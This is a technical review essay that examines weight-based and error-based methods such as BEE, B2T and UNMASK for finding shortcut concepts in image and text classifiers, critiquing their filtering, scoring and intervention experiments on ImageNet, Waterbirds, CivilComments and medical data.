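The distance is greatest at rank 4, so BEE keeps the first four concepts.

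Păduraru and colleagues compared this cut-off rule with simpler ones by adding the selected concepts to CLIP's prompts for Waterbirds, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. It was 50.3% with the cut-off, 46.3% with the top 30 candidates and 46.1% with the top fifth. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama as the filter gave 49.5%, so the choice of language model seems to matter less than the length of the list.

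The rule depends on the shape of the curve and sets no minimum score. In ImageNet, a concept scores zero only for the class it is least similar to, so practically every class will have plenty of positive scores and a place to cut. A concept making the cut is therefore no evidence that the class has a shortcut. With two classes, BEE can return an empty list for one of them, because each concept can have a positive score for only one class. This happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that the classifier sorts into blonde and non-blonde hair. BEE found concepts for "non-blonde hair" but none for "blonde hair".

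### The fire truck list

These are the top class-neutral concepts for "fire truck", with scores rounded to three decimals:

| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| firefighter spraying | 0.342 |
| group of firefighters | 0.335 |
| firefighters | 0.331 |
| firefighter | 0.315 |
| firefighter wearing | 0.284 |
| hydrant spraying | 0.268 |
| firefighter wearing a | 0.266 |
| firefighter cuts | 0.261 |
| farmall parked | 0.259 |
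| dashboard with flames | 0.258 |
| flames painted | 0.254 |

Seven of the eleven entries are about firefighters. BEE scores each phrase independently, so near-synonyms rise in the ranking together, and these seven should not count as separate pieces of evidence. BEE deliberately keeps singular and plural forms separate, because a word that occurs only in the plural could mean that the thing always appears in groups. Here both forms occur and score about the same.

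"Firefighter wearing" and "firefighter wearing a" differ only by an article, but their scores differ by 0.018, so a difference of that size evidently need not be meaningful. The scores of "hydrant spraying" and the last four entries all lie within 0.014 of each other, so their order is not informative. I would not read much into "firefighter spraying" scoring 0.027 higher than "firefighter" either.

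Some entries look odd because the filter deletes individual words and keeps the rest of the phrase. The caption behind "hydrant spraying" probably mentioned a fire hydrant, and the filter removed "fire" because it occurs in the class name. Farmall is a brand of tractor, and "tractor" is an ImageNet class, so "farmall parked" may come from a phrase about a parked Farmall tractor. Farmalls are typically red, so the entry may reflect the colour of fire engines more than farming.

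The published list doesn't include a score for "fire truck" itself, which would have given readers a reference point for the other scores. Scores from other datasets can't replace it. The top concept for waterbirds, "swimming in the water", scores only 0.115, but Waterbirds has just two classes, both birds. The lowest of two similarities will usually be much closer to the highest than the lowest of ImageNet's thousand.

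### Mistakes, data or weights

Other methods look for shortcuts in a classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced one called B2T (bias-to-text). For each class, B2T captions the pictures that the classifier got wrong and extracts common keywords with YAKE. It then uses CLIP to check each keyword a:

score(a) = average similarity of a to the wrongly classified pictures − average similarity of a to the correctly classified ones

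In ImageNet, B2T produced the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP had classified as bees. For the waterbirds in Waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, "forest" 2.27 and "bird" −0.09. B2T doesn't filter out class names, but this hardly matters here, because birds also appear in the correctly classified pictures and the subtraction cancels them out. A keyword can still name another class, as when "bee" came up for the class "fly" because some pictures labelled as flies show bees.

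B2T's keywords describe the conditions under which the classifier fails, so they are the opposite of the shortcut. "Forest" is a keyword for waterbirds because the classifier associates them with water. BEE's list for waterbirds contains the shortcut, "water".

The main weakness of an error-based method such as B2T is that it misses associations that cause no errors in the test pictures. For example, a classifier might predict "fire truck" whenever it detects firefighters. If every test picture of firefighters also shows a fire truck, these predictions are all correct, and B2T has no mistakes to caption. The fire truck vector would still point towards "firefighter", because correct predictions also shape the weights during training. BEE can therefore find the association without any misclassified pictures, but confirming that it causes errors still requires pictures that show firefighters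 or a fire truck without the other.

Păduraru and colleagues tested a version of this situation by removing all training pictures that contradict the known shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. They then trained layers with a penalty that pushes all class weight vectors to be equally similar to each listed concept. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with random concepts that had passed the filter and 57.9% with BEE's concepts. On CelebA, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. The Waterbirds result suggests that ranking the concepts helps beyond filtering them, but knowing the concepts was not enough to repair the CelebA classifier.

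A third group of methods analyses the data without needing a trained classifier. One can use SpLiCE this way by looking for words that are frequent in the decompositions of one class and rare in those of the others. In Lg, a 2024 method by Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki, a language model proposes concepts based on the captions, and CLIP estimates how specific each one is to a class. Păduraru and colleagues raise two objections to such methods. Averaging over a large dataset can hide a rare concept, and a correlation in the data may be harder to learn than the class itself, in which case the classifier may never learn it. The lilac flowers in the monarch butterfly pictures could be an example of the second.

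BEE's score does not count how often a concept occurs, so a phrase from a handful of captions can rank as high as a common one. Frequency still matters before scoring. A rare concept has to be among YAKE's top phrases to become a candidate, and it has few training pictures through which to influence the weights.

For Waterbirds, Păduraru and colleagues list examples of the concepts that each method found. They assign B2T's keywords to the class that the background favours:

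| Method | Based on | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2T | mistakes | forest, woods, tree, branch | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| SpLiCE | data | bamboo, perched, rainforest | flying |
| Lg | data | forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree | beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |
| BEE | weights | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond |

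All four methods found the woodland background, and all except SpLiCE found the water. This is unsurprising, because the shortcut in Waterbirds is strong and the dataset includes birds on the wrong background. The table therefore offers little support for examining a classifier's weights rather than its mistakes. The case for BEE depends on datasets like ImageNet, where nobody has collected such counterexamples.

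Weight-based detection can also work without captions or a filter for class names. Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, study medical images, where a classifier might rely on which scanner took the picture. They compare the weights of the layer that makes the diagnosis with those of a layer that predicts the scanner or other metadata from the same embeddings. If the two align, the diagnosis probably uses that information. The method detected shortcuts they had deliberately induced. However, it can only test for attributes that someone has already thought of and recorded, whereas BEE can find concepts nobody was looking for, such as "firefighter".

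## Bald eagles, coffeemakers and offensive comments: what the filtered lists contain

Păduraru and colleagues published lists of class-neutral concepts for nine ImageNet classes, including "fire truck". Many entries on the other eight lists are not shortcuts in the way that a fire crew is. Some are close relatives of the class, one is its main ingredient, and a few even name other ImageNet classes. The published lists are plain rankings, but their entries fall roughly into these kinds:

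| Kind of concept | Class | Examples with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling category | bald eagle | osprey flying 0.289, osprey 0.274, emu standing 0.238 |
| | American lobster | large shrimp 0.309, mussels 0.280 |
| Object of similar use | coffeemaker | thermos 0.408, kettle 0.405 |
| | ballpoint pen | markers 0.361, sharpie 0.346 |
| Look-alike | crossword | crochet squares 0.283, checkerboard 0.238 |
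| | guacamole | peridot (a green gemstone) 0.273 |
| Ingredient | guacamole | avocado 0.313 |
| Context | bald eagle | row of american flags 0.265 |
| | crossword | reading a newspaper 0.305 |
| | doormat | brick sidewalk 0.371 |
| Unclear | ballpoint pen | wearing a pilot 0.363 |
| | eraser | band aid cookie 0.348, nose sticking 0.340 |

Only the context entries clearly fit the definition of a shortcut. Ospreys are not an ImageNet class, so a classifier shown one has no correct answer, and "bald eagle" is a sensible guess for a large bird of prey. A weight vector that represents eagles well should be fairly close to "osprey". Similarly, ImageNet's original name for the coffeemaker class is "coffeepot", and a coffeepot has a spout and handle like many kettles.

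Captioning errors can also make the lists harder to interpret. One entry for coffeemakers is "kettle kettle kettle kettle" (0.373), which suggests that the captioning model got stuck repeating a word. If it also labeled some coffeepots as kettles, or crossword grids as crochet squares, those phrases misname the class itself rather than describe things that appear beside it.

### How relatives and ingredients pass the filter

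For ImageNet, the filter deletes class names and their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. For "bald eagle", it also deletes "eagle", "bird of prey" and other broader terms up to "animal", along with any narrower kinds of bald eagle. It does not reach "osprey" from "bald eagle", because that would require going up to "bird of prey" and then down another branch.

Deleting everything under every broader term would not work, because the broadest terms cover nearly all nouns. The search would have to stop at some level, and the right level probably differs between birds and kitchenware. Sammani and colleagues' filter, which also deletes other species in the same category, would probably remove "osprey".

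Parts and ingredients pass the filter for a similar reason. A beak is neither a kind of eagle nor a category that includes eagles. Likewise, "avocado" is neither broader nor narrower than "guacamole". But guacamole is mostly mashed avocado, so avocado is a very unlikely shortcut for recognizing it.

Words with several senses also cause problems. "Seafood" scores 0.281 for American lobster, and most people would call it a broader term. But WordNet puts "seafood" above its entry for lobster meat, which is separate from the entry for the animal that ImageNet uses as its class.

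Some entries should not have passed even under the written rules. "Vase" is an ImageNet class, as is "Band Aid", yet "vases and vases" scores 0.376 for coffeemaker. "American" occurs in the class name "American lobster", yet "row of american flags" survived whole. Probably the program fails to reduce "vases" to "vase", or treats "american" and "American" as different words. The error with the flags did no harm, since the rule would only have shortened the phrase to "row of flags".

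Deleting single words can also produce misleading fragments. "Stovetop maker" (0.377) was probably "stovetop coffee maker" before the filter removed "coffee" because it occurs in the class name "coffee mug".

The top concept for ballpoint pens is "wearing a pilot", which probably lost a final noun such as "helmet". Pilot is also a brand of pens, which may be why the phrase ranks so high. If so, an accident of filtering turned a caption about clothing into the top concept for pens.

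### Shortcuts that the filter removes

The filter compares each phrase with all 1,000 classes, so it can also delete real shortcuts. Kim and colleagues had found that the concept "Siberian husky" mattered for dogsleds, which is a shortcut because a dogsled without dogs is still a dogsled. BEE's rules keep "Siberian husky" off the dogsled list because it is itself a class, and they exclude "dog" because it is a broader term for more than a hundred ImageNet breeds.

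The filter would probably also remove the basketball players' jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found, because "jersey" is one of ImageNet's names for its T-shirt class. This over-filtering gets worse as the number of classes grows. With Waterbirds, the filter only has to remove birds and their broader terms, so the scenery stays.

Păduraru and colleagues limit over-filtering by deleting only the offending words from a phrase and keeping the rest. They limit under-filtering on the smaller datasets by using two filters, so that WordNet can catch obvious class instances that the language model missed. Neither measure helps with ospreys or avocados, and they did not run the ImageNet lists through the language model.

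Their comparison of Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo as filters on Waterbirds shows that two models can apply the same instruction differently. Llama shortened "yellow and black bird standing" to "standing", while GPT-3.5 kept "yellow and black standing". Plumage is a feature of the bird, so Llama's answer is closer to the definition of class-neutral. But GPT-3.5 reduced "flying over the ocean" to "ocean", while Llama kept "flying".

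The two filters led to similar accuracy when the surviving concepts went into CLIP's prompts, averaging 86.3% with Llama and 84.5% with GPT-3.5, with an even smaller gap for the worst group. This suggests that the prompts work about equally well with either filter, but it doesn't show that the filters remove the right phrases, because accuracy depends heavily on how the prompts use the concepts. When each class's prompts contained only the concepts that favour it, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 16.7%, although those concepts had passed the same filter. A better test would be to have people mark a sample of surviving and deleted phrases as neutral or not, which would measure how often the filters keep phrases that aren't neutral and delete ones that are.

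### "Hate" as a neutral word

The method also works on text. CivilComments is a collection of 1.8 million comments that people posted online, and the two classes are "offensive" and "non-offensive". Păduraru and colleagues took phrases directly from the comments and used mGTE, a text encoder, in place of CLIP. After both filters, 587 candidates remained. These are all the concepts for "offensive":

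| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| hypocrisy | 0.047 |
| troll | 0.036 |
| silly | 0.030 |
| hate | 0.014 |
| silly how do you study | 0.003 |
| spite | 0.003 |
| kid you have the absolute | 0.002 |

"Troll" and "silly" are insults when a commenter aims them at someone, and many comments are offensive partly because they express hate. These concepts are related to offensiveness itself, unlike a forest, which is only a bird's surroundings. "Hypocrisy" is more likely to be a shortcut, because the word often appears in hostile arguments but is not abusive in itself.

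WordNet was little help in filtering this list because it links nouns and verbs to broader and narrower terms, but not adjectives, and "offensive" in this sense is an adjective. The filtering therefore depended mostly on Llama, which was instructed to remove instances of the class, and the single word "hate" is not an offensive comment. For abstract classes like this one, removing instances still leaves much of the class's meaning in the list.

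A classifier still shouldn't treat every comment containing "hate" as offensive. "I hate Mondays" is harmless, as is a report on hate crime. The word is legitimate evidence in some comments and a shortcut in others, so a filter that must keep or delete it everywhere will sometimes be wrong.

The list was still useful. In Păduraru and colleagues' penalty experiment on the comments, worst-group accuracy was 18.6% without the penalty, 19.1% when random concepts from the filtered pool were penalised, and 31.3% when BEE's concepts were, which is still poor for a two-class task. The penalty covered the concepts for both classes together, so the result does not show whether neutralising "hate" helped.

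### Misreading a filtered ranking

BEE deleted "eagle" and "bird" before it ranked anything, so the top entry, "osprey flying", is only the highest-ranked of the remaining entries and not necessarily the classifier's main reason for choosing the class. The classifier may depend mostly on features that "eagle" would have described and that ospreys also have.

A high place on one list does not even mean that the concept favours that class most. The score subtracts a concept's lowest similarity to any class, and this number is the same whichever class one is scoring. It therefore cancels when one compares the same concept on two lists, and the difference between the scores is exactly the difference in similarity:

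| Concept | Score on one list | Score on another | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| crochet blanket | doormat 0.342 | crossword 0.225 | 0.117 |
| crayons | eraser 0.387 | ballpoint pen 0.306 | 0.081 |
| crochet squares | doormat 0.315 | crossword 0.283 | 0.032 |
| markers | ballpoint pen 0.361 | eraser 0.339 | 0.021 |

In the crossword list, 20 of the 35 entries mention crochet, but moving an embedding towards "crochet squares" raises the doormat score more than the crossword score. It may raise the scores of some of the other 998 classes even more. The list alone therefore doesn't show that crochet would make the classifier predict "crossword".

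Treating every listed concept as a shortcut can damage a classifier. The penalty that Păduraru and colleagues used on the smaller datasets, if applied to the guacamole list, would push the guacamole vector to be no closer to "avocado" than the fire truck vector is. The project page, *bee aware of spuriousness*, more cautiously describes the output as a shortlist of "suspicious concepts" to stress test and audit. That description is fair if someone removes concepts that belong to the class, such as avocado, before using the list to change a classifier.

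The absence of a concept is even harder to interpret. The bald eagle list has just seven entries, and none mentions sky, snow or fish. The published list would look the same whether the classifier ignores these concepts, the captioner rarely mentioned them, the keyword extractor dropped them, the filter deleted them or they fell below the cut-off.

The example from CivilComments is more worrying because researchers use this dataset to study bias against social and ethnic groups. In the first version of their paper, Păduraru and colleagues included phrases with negative scores in the "offensive" ranking. "Muslim Canadians Party" came ninth with a score of −0.002, and "Canadian Muslims" came seventeenth with −0.009. Both phrases are slightly closer to "non-offensive", so neither is on the final list.

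But almost all of the 587 candidates are closer to "non-offensive", which makes zero a questionable dividing line. Compared with the other candidates, these two phrases are unusually close to "offensive". Someone auditing the classifier for religious bias would want to investigate them but would not find them on the final list.

### What training added to the score

BEE's scores mix what training added with associations the text encoder already had, so the most convincing entry on the bald eagle list, American flags, may not come from ImageNet's pictures. The bald eagle is a national symbol of the United States, and a text encoder could easily connect it with the flag without seeing those pictures.

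The obvious control is to run the same ranking with the untrained weights, which are the embeddings of the class names. If the flags rank just as high, the list gives no evidence that training taught the classifier to associate them with eagles. *bee aware of spuriousness* comes close to this idea when it defines the drift of a class as its final weight vector minus its starting vector, and states that this drift "captures what optimization rewarded".

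Simply subtracting the old similarity from the new one has a flaw, however. The weight vectors always have length one, so a vector that turns towards something new must lose part of its original direction. Let w⁰ be the starting vector, w the final one and θ the angle between them. Then

w = cos θ · w⁰ + sin θ · u

where u is a vector of length one at right angles to w⁰. It represents the direction that training added. For a concept with embedding c, the final similarity is

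w · c = cos θ (w⁰ · c) + sin θ (u · c)

The first term is what remains of the old association, and the second is what training contributed. Suppose that cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6, with these made-up values for a bald eagle vector:

| Concept | Starting similarity | Similarity to u | Final similarity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| osprey | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| american flags | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
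| snow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.22 |

"Osprey" ranks first by final similarity and "snow" ranks last. The order reverses when the concepts are ranked by similarity to u, the direction that training added, which shows that training added "snow" most. The change in similarity for "osprey" is negative, even though u points slightly towards it, because the turn weakened its strong starting association. Scoring concepts by u · c avoids this problem.

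The control would separate the sources of an association, but it would not show which associations matter for predictions. The classifier uses the whole final vector, so a link between eagles and flags that came from the text encoder can still cause mistakes. The final ranking is therefore more useful for learning how the classifier might fail. The untrained ranking helps in deciding whether to collect different pictures, since new pictures are unlikely to fix an association that the old ones did not create.

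BEE finds the known shortcut in Waterbirds, but that does not establish whether its ranking comes from training. The word "water" is part of the name "waterbird", so the starting vector is probably close to "water" before the classifier has seen any pictures. The comparison with random concepts does not establish this either, because a ranking with untrained weights might do as well as BEE's. Adding that ranking to the experiment as a third condition would show how much the training contributes.

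Păduraru and colleagues present evidence that the correlations come mainly from the dataset, but that evidence does not cover "row of american flags" or "wearing a pilot". Those two concepts could be on the lists only because of the names of their classes.

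## Firefighters beside a peafowl: testing whether the listed concepts change predictions

BEE lists concepts based on the similarity of two vectors, which does not show that a concept changes any prediction. Păduraru and colleagues tested whether three listed concepts do so by putting each one into pictures of an unrelated animal and counting how often the classifier switched to the class whose list the concept came from.

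Each test used two prompts for the image generator FLUX.1-dev. One asked for an animal that is an ImageNet class, and the other asked for the same animal with the listed concept. The researchers generated 1,000 images per prompt and checked by hand that the images matched their prompts. The classifier was a linear layer on CLIP embeddings, the same one from which BEE's ImageNet lists come.

| Content of the picture | Classified as the animal | Classified as the suspected class |
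|---|---|---|
| peafowl | 100.0% | fire truck 0.0% |
| peafowl and firemen | 5.3% | fire truck 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | crossword 0.0% |
| the same breed in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | crossword 36.6% |
| Bernese Mountain Dog | 99.8% | American lobster 0.0% |
| the same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | American lobster 37.2% |

The peafowl result is the most convincing. The classifier could choose among 999 wrong ImageNet classes for a peafowl, yet it assigned 93.4% of the pictures with firemen to the one that BEE's list indicated. It assigned only 1.3% to any other wrong class. If the firemen had merely drawn attention away from the bird, the errors should have been spread over more classes, such as those for helmets and clothing.

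In the newspaper case, the classifier recognised the dog in fewer than half of the plain pictures, so the rise in "crossword" predictions from 0% to 36.6% is better evidence than the fall in accuracy. But the classifier labelled 62.5% of the newspaper pictures as something other than the dog or a crossword. Newspapers also print crosswords, and a small puzzle on a generated page is harder to rule out than a fire truck behind a peafowl.

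With shrimp and pasta, the classifier labeled 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster" and put 52.2% in classes other than the lobster and the dog. Some of that 52.2% may have been reasonable, since ImageNet has classes for plates and for carbonara, a pasta dish. ImageNet has no class for shrimp, so a classifier responding to the shrimp has to output another class, and lobster is one of the closest. This test shows that food in a picture can make the classifier miss a dog. It is weak evidence that the classifier relies on shrimp as a shortcut for predicting lobsters, because the two animals look alike.

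### What else changed in the pictures

Păduraru and colleagues report this test for three of the 368,170 candidate concepts in the ImageNet run. They say they had found that these three induce another class, so the three are probably among the more successful ones. The results do not show how often a listed concept would have this effect. A better test would draw concepts at random from different levels of the ranking and check whether those with higher scores change the predictions more.

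The longer prompts also change the image in ways other than adding the concept. "A photo of a peafowl" suggests a portrait in which the bird fills the frame. Adding firemen puts several people in the picture and probably makes the bird smaller. A matched control would add something similar that is not on the list, such as chefs.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that adding chefs lowered the accuracy from 100% to 60% and never led to "fire truck". Then the presence of people could account for 40 of the 94.7 percentage points that the classifier lost with firemen, but the firemen would still be needed to explain why 93.4% of the answers were "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues ran no such control. This matters more for the two dogs, where the classifier did not assign most of the pictures to the suspected class.

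A smaller test with another image generator suggests that composition matters. Păduraru and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to make 20 images of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. The classifier correctly labelled all the images of a peafowl alone and half of those with a firefighter, and it labelled the rest "fire truck". An accuracy of 50% on only 20 images is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, but hardly with the 5.3% from FLUX. The bird took up a large part of the ChatGPT-4o images, which may be why the classifier recognised it more often.

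They also searched Google News for real photographs of the same combination and report the same statistics as for ChatGPT-4o, but do not say how many photographs they found. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to FLUX, but how large it is in ordinary photographs remains very uncertain.

The tests show that firefighters can be enough to make this classifier predict "fire truck" when there is no truck, but not that it needs firefighters to recognise a truck. It might classify every unattended fire truck correctly and still label a picture of firefighters beside a peafowl "fire truck". Testing it on pictures of trucks without crews would show whether it needs the firefighters.

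The tests also do not show that training on ImageNet caused the mistake, because Păduraru and colleagues do not report how the untrained layer classifies the same pictures.

### The same pictures in other classifiers

Păduraru and colleagues then gave the peafowl and Bernese Mountain Dog pictures to more than 100 other trained ImageNet classifiers. Nearly all of them recognised the peafowl alone in every picture. Their accuracy once the firemen were there varied enormously:

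| Classifier | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese Mountain Dog alone | Bernese Mountain Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-small | 92.9% | 96.3% | 78.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |

About a third of the classifiers recognised fewer than half of the peafowl with firemen, while about a quarter recognised more than 90%. The main text shows ten classifiers, the best of which recognised 81.5%, so readers who skip the appendix will think the classifiers did worse overall than they did.

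The two ResNet-50 rows are for networks with the same design, both trained on ImageNet, but the newer weights come from an improved training procedure. Accuracy with firemen was 30.1% with the older weights and 80.1% with the newer ones. A link between firefighters and fire trucks in the training pictures therefore does not determine how easily firefighters will mislead a classifier.

These results are also weaker evidence that the shortcut comes from ImageNet than Păduraru and colleagues suggest. They report only how often these classifiers answered correctly, not how often the classifiers answered "fire truck". ResNet-50 may have sometimes answered with another wrong class, and a crowded picture could cause such errors without any learned link to fire trucks.

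The dog pictures give another reason to suspect composition. A large RegNet classifier recognised the Bernese Mountain Dog in 54.4% of the plain pictures and 67.8% of those with shrimp and pasta. The added food is very unlikely to make a dog easier to identify, so the longer prompt must have changed something else, perhaps the dog's pose or its distance from the camera.

### Adding a patch to a skin lesion

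Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, inserted objects into close-up photographs of skin lesions, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. In their dataset, many benign lesions appear next to coloured calibration patches, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

Their concepts come from a vision-language model, which writes text about pictures. They trained this model on unlabelled nature photographs, rewarding descriptions that fit their own picture better than other pictures. They gave it no class names and no information about patches, but for the skin lesions it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which are class-neutral without any filtering.

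Xiang and colleagues inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that a linear classifier had recognised correctly, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. This is much cleaner evidence than the peafowl pictures because the lesion and the framing stayed the same, although inserting some other object would have shown whether the effect requires a patch.

They also removed 6,463 pictures that scored highly on the patch concepts from the training data and retrained the classifier. The error rate after inserting a patch fell to 59.9%, so a patch still makes the classifier miss most of the malignant lesions it would otherwise catch.

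It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from removing patches. The patches occur in a collection that contains only benign lesions, and 95.5% of the removed pictures came from it. The filter therefore removed more than 6,100 benign examples, and training on fewer benign examples may make a classifier predict "benign" less often, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign pictures without patches would have distinguished the two explanations.

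The method also needed more supervision than obtaining the phrases did. Xiang and colleagues chose which concepts to filter on by ranking groups of concepts by how well they identified pictures from the collection with patches. Someone who did not already suspect the patches would have had the right phrases in the list but no such ranking to pick them out.

### Adding and removing words

Text allows similarly precise changes. Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to a classifier that reads medical notes from chest examinations, taken from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, and predicts whether the examination found a problem. BEE listed "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" as concepts for "no finding". This fits the training notes, which tend to name the disease if there is one and otherwise often say the examination showed no issues.

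The researchers added "chest examination" to every note, a phrase that does not change the correct answer. Recall for "no finding" notes (the share the classifier labels correctly) rose by 2.1%, while recall for notes with a finding fell by 2.2%. These changes are in the expected direction but small, and without a comparison phrase we cannot tell whether these particular words matter.

They also wrote a sentence stating that both the examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". That mistake would be dangerous in a hospital. However, the sentence does not name a disease, whereas real notes with findings usually do, so the listed phrases may only partly explain the error.

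*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests text classifiers by removing patterns instead of adding them. In its main task, a classifier labels a pair of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes a short program for each that can check any text for it. Statistical tests then reduce the candidates to ten patterns associated with a label.

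For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the two sentences. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier uses the pattern if the rewriting lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. When they audited 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

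Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models trained on the same examples. Removing negations lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. The largest effect, 15.0 points, came from reducing the number of words the two sentences share. As with the two versions of ResNet-50, models trained on the same data relied on the patterns to different degrees, and a list based on the data alone could not show this difference.

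The pattern with the strongest association in the data, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation need not influence a classifier. That is true in general, but this is not a great example. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negations. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few texts to detect the effect reliably.

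Ravuru and Srivastava's results for CivilComments show that removing a concept can change a classifier's predictions even when the concept is not a shortcut. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. They count this pattern as spurious, but insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The words "troll" and "silly" on BEE's list for "offensive" raise the same problem.

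Removing religious keywords lowered the probability by 43.0 points. BEE's list for "offensive" contains no religious terms, but it comes from a different classifier, so BEE did not necessarily miss a shortcut. The 43.0 points probably overstate the effect of religious words alone, because the rewriting removed every listed pattern in a comment at once.

For classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative, none of the 13 tested patterns passed. All were groups of words such as "awesome" or "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. But the rewriting has to preserve the meaning, so it presumably replaces one word of praise with another. The prediction would then stay the same even if the classifier relied only on words of praise.

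### Using the concepts to improve a classifier

If a list contains real shortcuts, it should help people correct for them. Păduraru and colleagues first tested this by changing only CLIP's prompts. They added the concepts listed for either class to the prompts of both, then scored each class by the prompt that best matched the picture. A forest in the picture now favours "landbird" less strongly, because both classes have a prompt that mentions it.

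They compared BEE's concepts with those from B2T, SpLiCE and Lg:

| Concepts in the prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 84.2% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| B2T | 48.1% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 88.0% |
| SpLiCE | 48.1% | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Lg | 46.1% | 85.9% | 50.6% | 87.2% |
| BEE | 50.3% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 85.7% |

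On Waterbirds, every method improved the worst group by more than 10 points, and BEE was only 2.2 points ahead of the next best. On CelebA, BEE's concepts made almost no difference to the worst group and lowered the average by 2 points. For the online comments, the worst group improved from 33.1% to 53.2%, but the average fell from 80.2% to 71.0%.

Lg's poor result on CelebA may be partly due to class names among its concepts. One concept, "blonde hair", is also one of the two classes, so if the prompts combine every concept with both classes, one prompt will describe blonde hair with non-blonde hair. This is a practical reason to filter out class names, besides their effect on explanations.

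The prompts provide little evidence about whether a trained classifier uses the concepts, because this experiment never involves the trained layer that BEE analysed. They show that the concepts describe differences between groups of pictures. This is useful, but concepts that the layer doesn't use could also describe such differences.

The training penalty is more relevant, since it changes the weights themselves. For a concept with text embedding c and N classes, it is

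penalty(c) = (100² / N) Σ (w_k · c − m)²

where the sum runs over the classes, w_k is the weight vector of class k and m is the average of w_k · c over all classes. If "forest" has a similarity of 0.30 to "landbird" and 0.20 to "waterbird", m is 0.25 and the penalty is 5,000 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 25. It falls to zero when both similarities are equal, so that "forest" favours neither class. Training adds a tenth of the average penalty over all listed concepts to the usual loss.

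The penalty experiment used training data without any examples that contradict the known shortcut. Its worst-group results, including those for Lg's concepts, were:

| Concepts in the penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Random class-neutral concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Lg | 50.4% | 8.3% | not tested |
| BEE | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

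The random concepts are the matched control that the peafowl pictures lack, because they passed the same filter and differ only in how the researchers selected them. On Waterbirds, they did 3.4 points better than no penalty, which is within the variation between training runs. BEE's concepts did 11.3 points better than the random ones and 7.5 points better than Lg's. This is good evidence that BEE's Waterbirds list contains concepts the layer relies on, but it doesn't show which ones. The comparison did not include SpLiCE.

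A standard remedy, GroupDRO, reached only 38.9% on Waterbirds. It gives more weight to whichever group the classifier handles worst, but the difficult groups were missing from the training data. A list of concepts can still help because the penalty requires only the concepts' names, not pictures of waterbirds on land.

### A feeder for the hummingbird

Some named shortcuts have not been individually tested by intervention. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) looked for shortcuts inside vision transformers, a common type of image model. They trained a second network to approximate part of the transformer's computation using units that are rarely active, then interpreted each unit from the pictures that activate it most. The weights between units indicate which concepts feed into others.

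Chen and colleagues call a concept spurious if it has a strong connection to the class but is rarely active in pictures of it. They found "bird feeder" for "hummingbird" and "graffiti" for "freight car", which both agree with earlier research on ImageNet. But they did not report removing the feeder from pictures or switching off its unit, so the claim that the model relies on feeders is based on the weights and on how often the units are active together.

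They did test the connections more generally, by replacing the activations of the ten most strongly connected concepts with their average values for 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random concepts did not lower it. This supports the method as a whole but does not show what any single concept, such as the feeder, contributes.

On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues intervened on the suspected shortcut. They identified the concepts that matter in pictures with water and pictures with land, kept those common to both as likely bird features, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%. Removing land-related words by hand with SpLiCE gave 60%, and neutralising the same number of random active concepts gave 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered.

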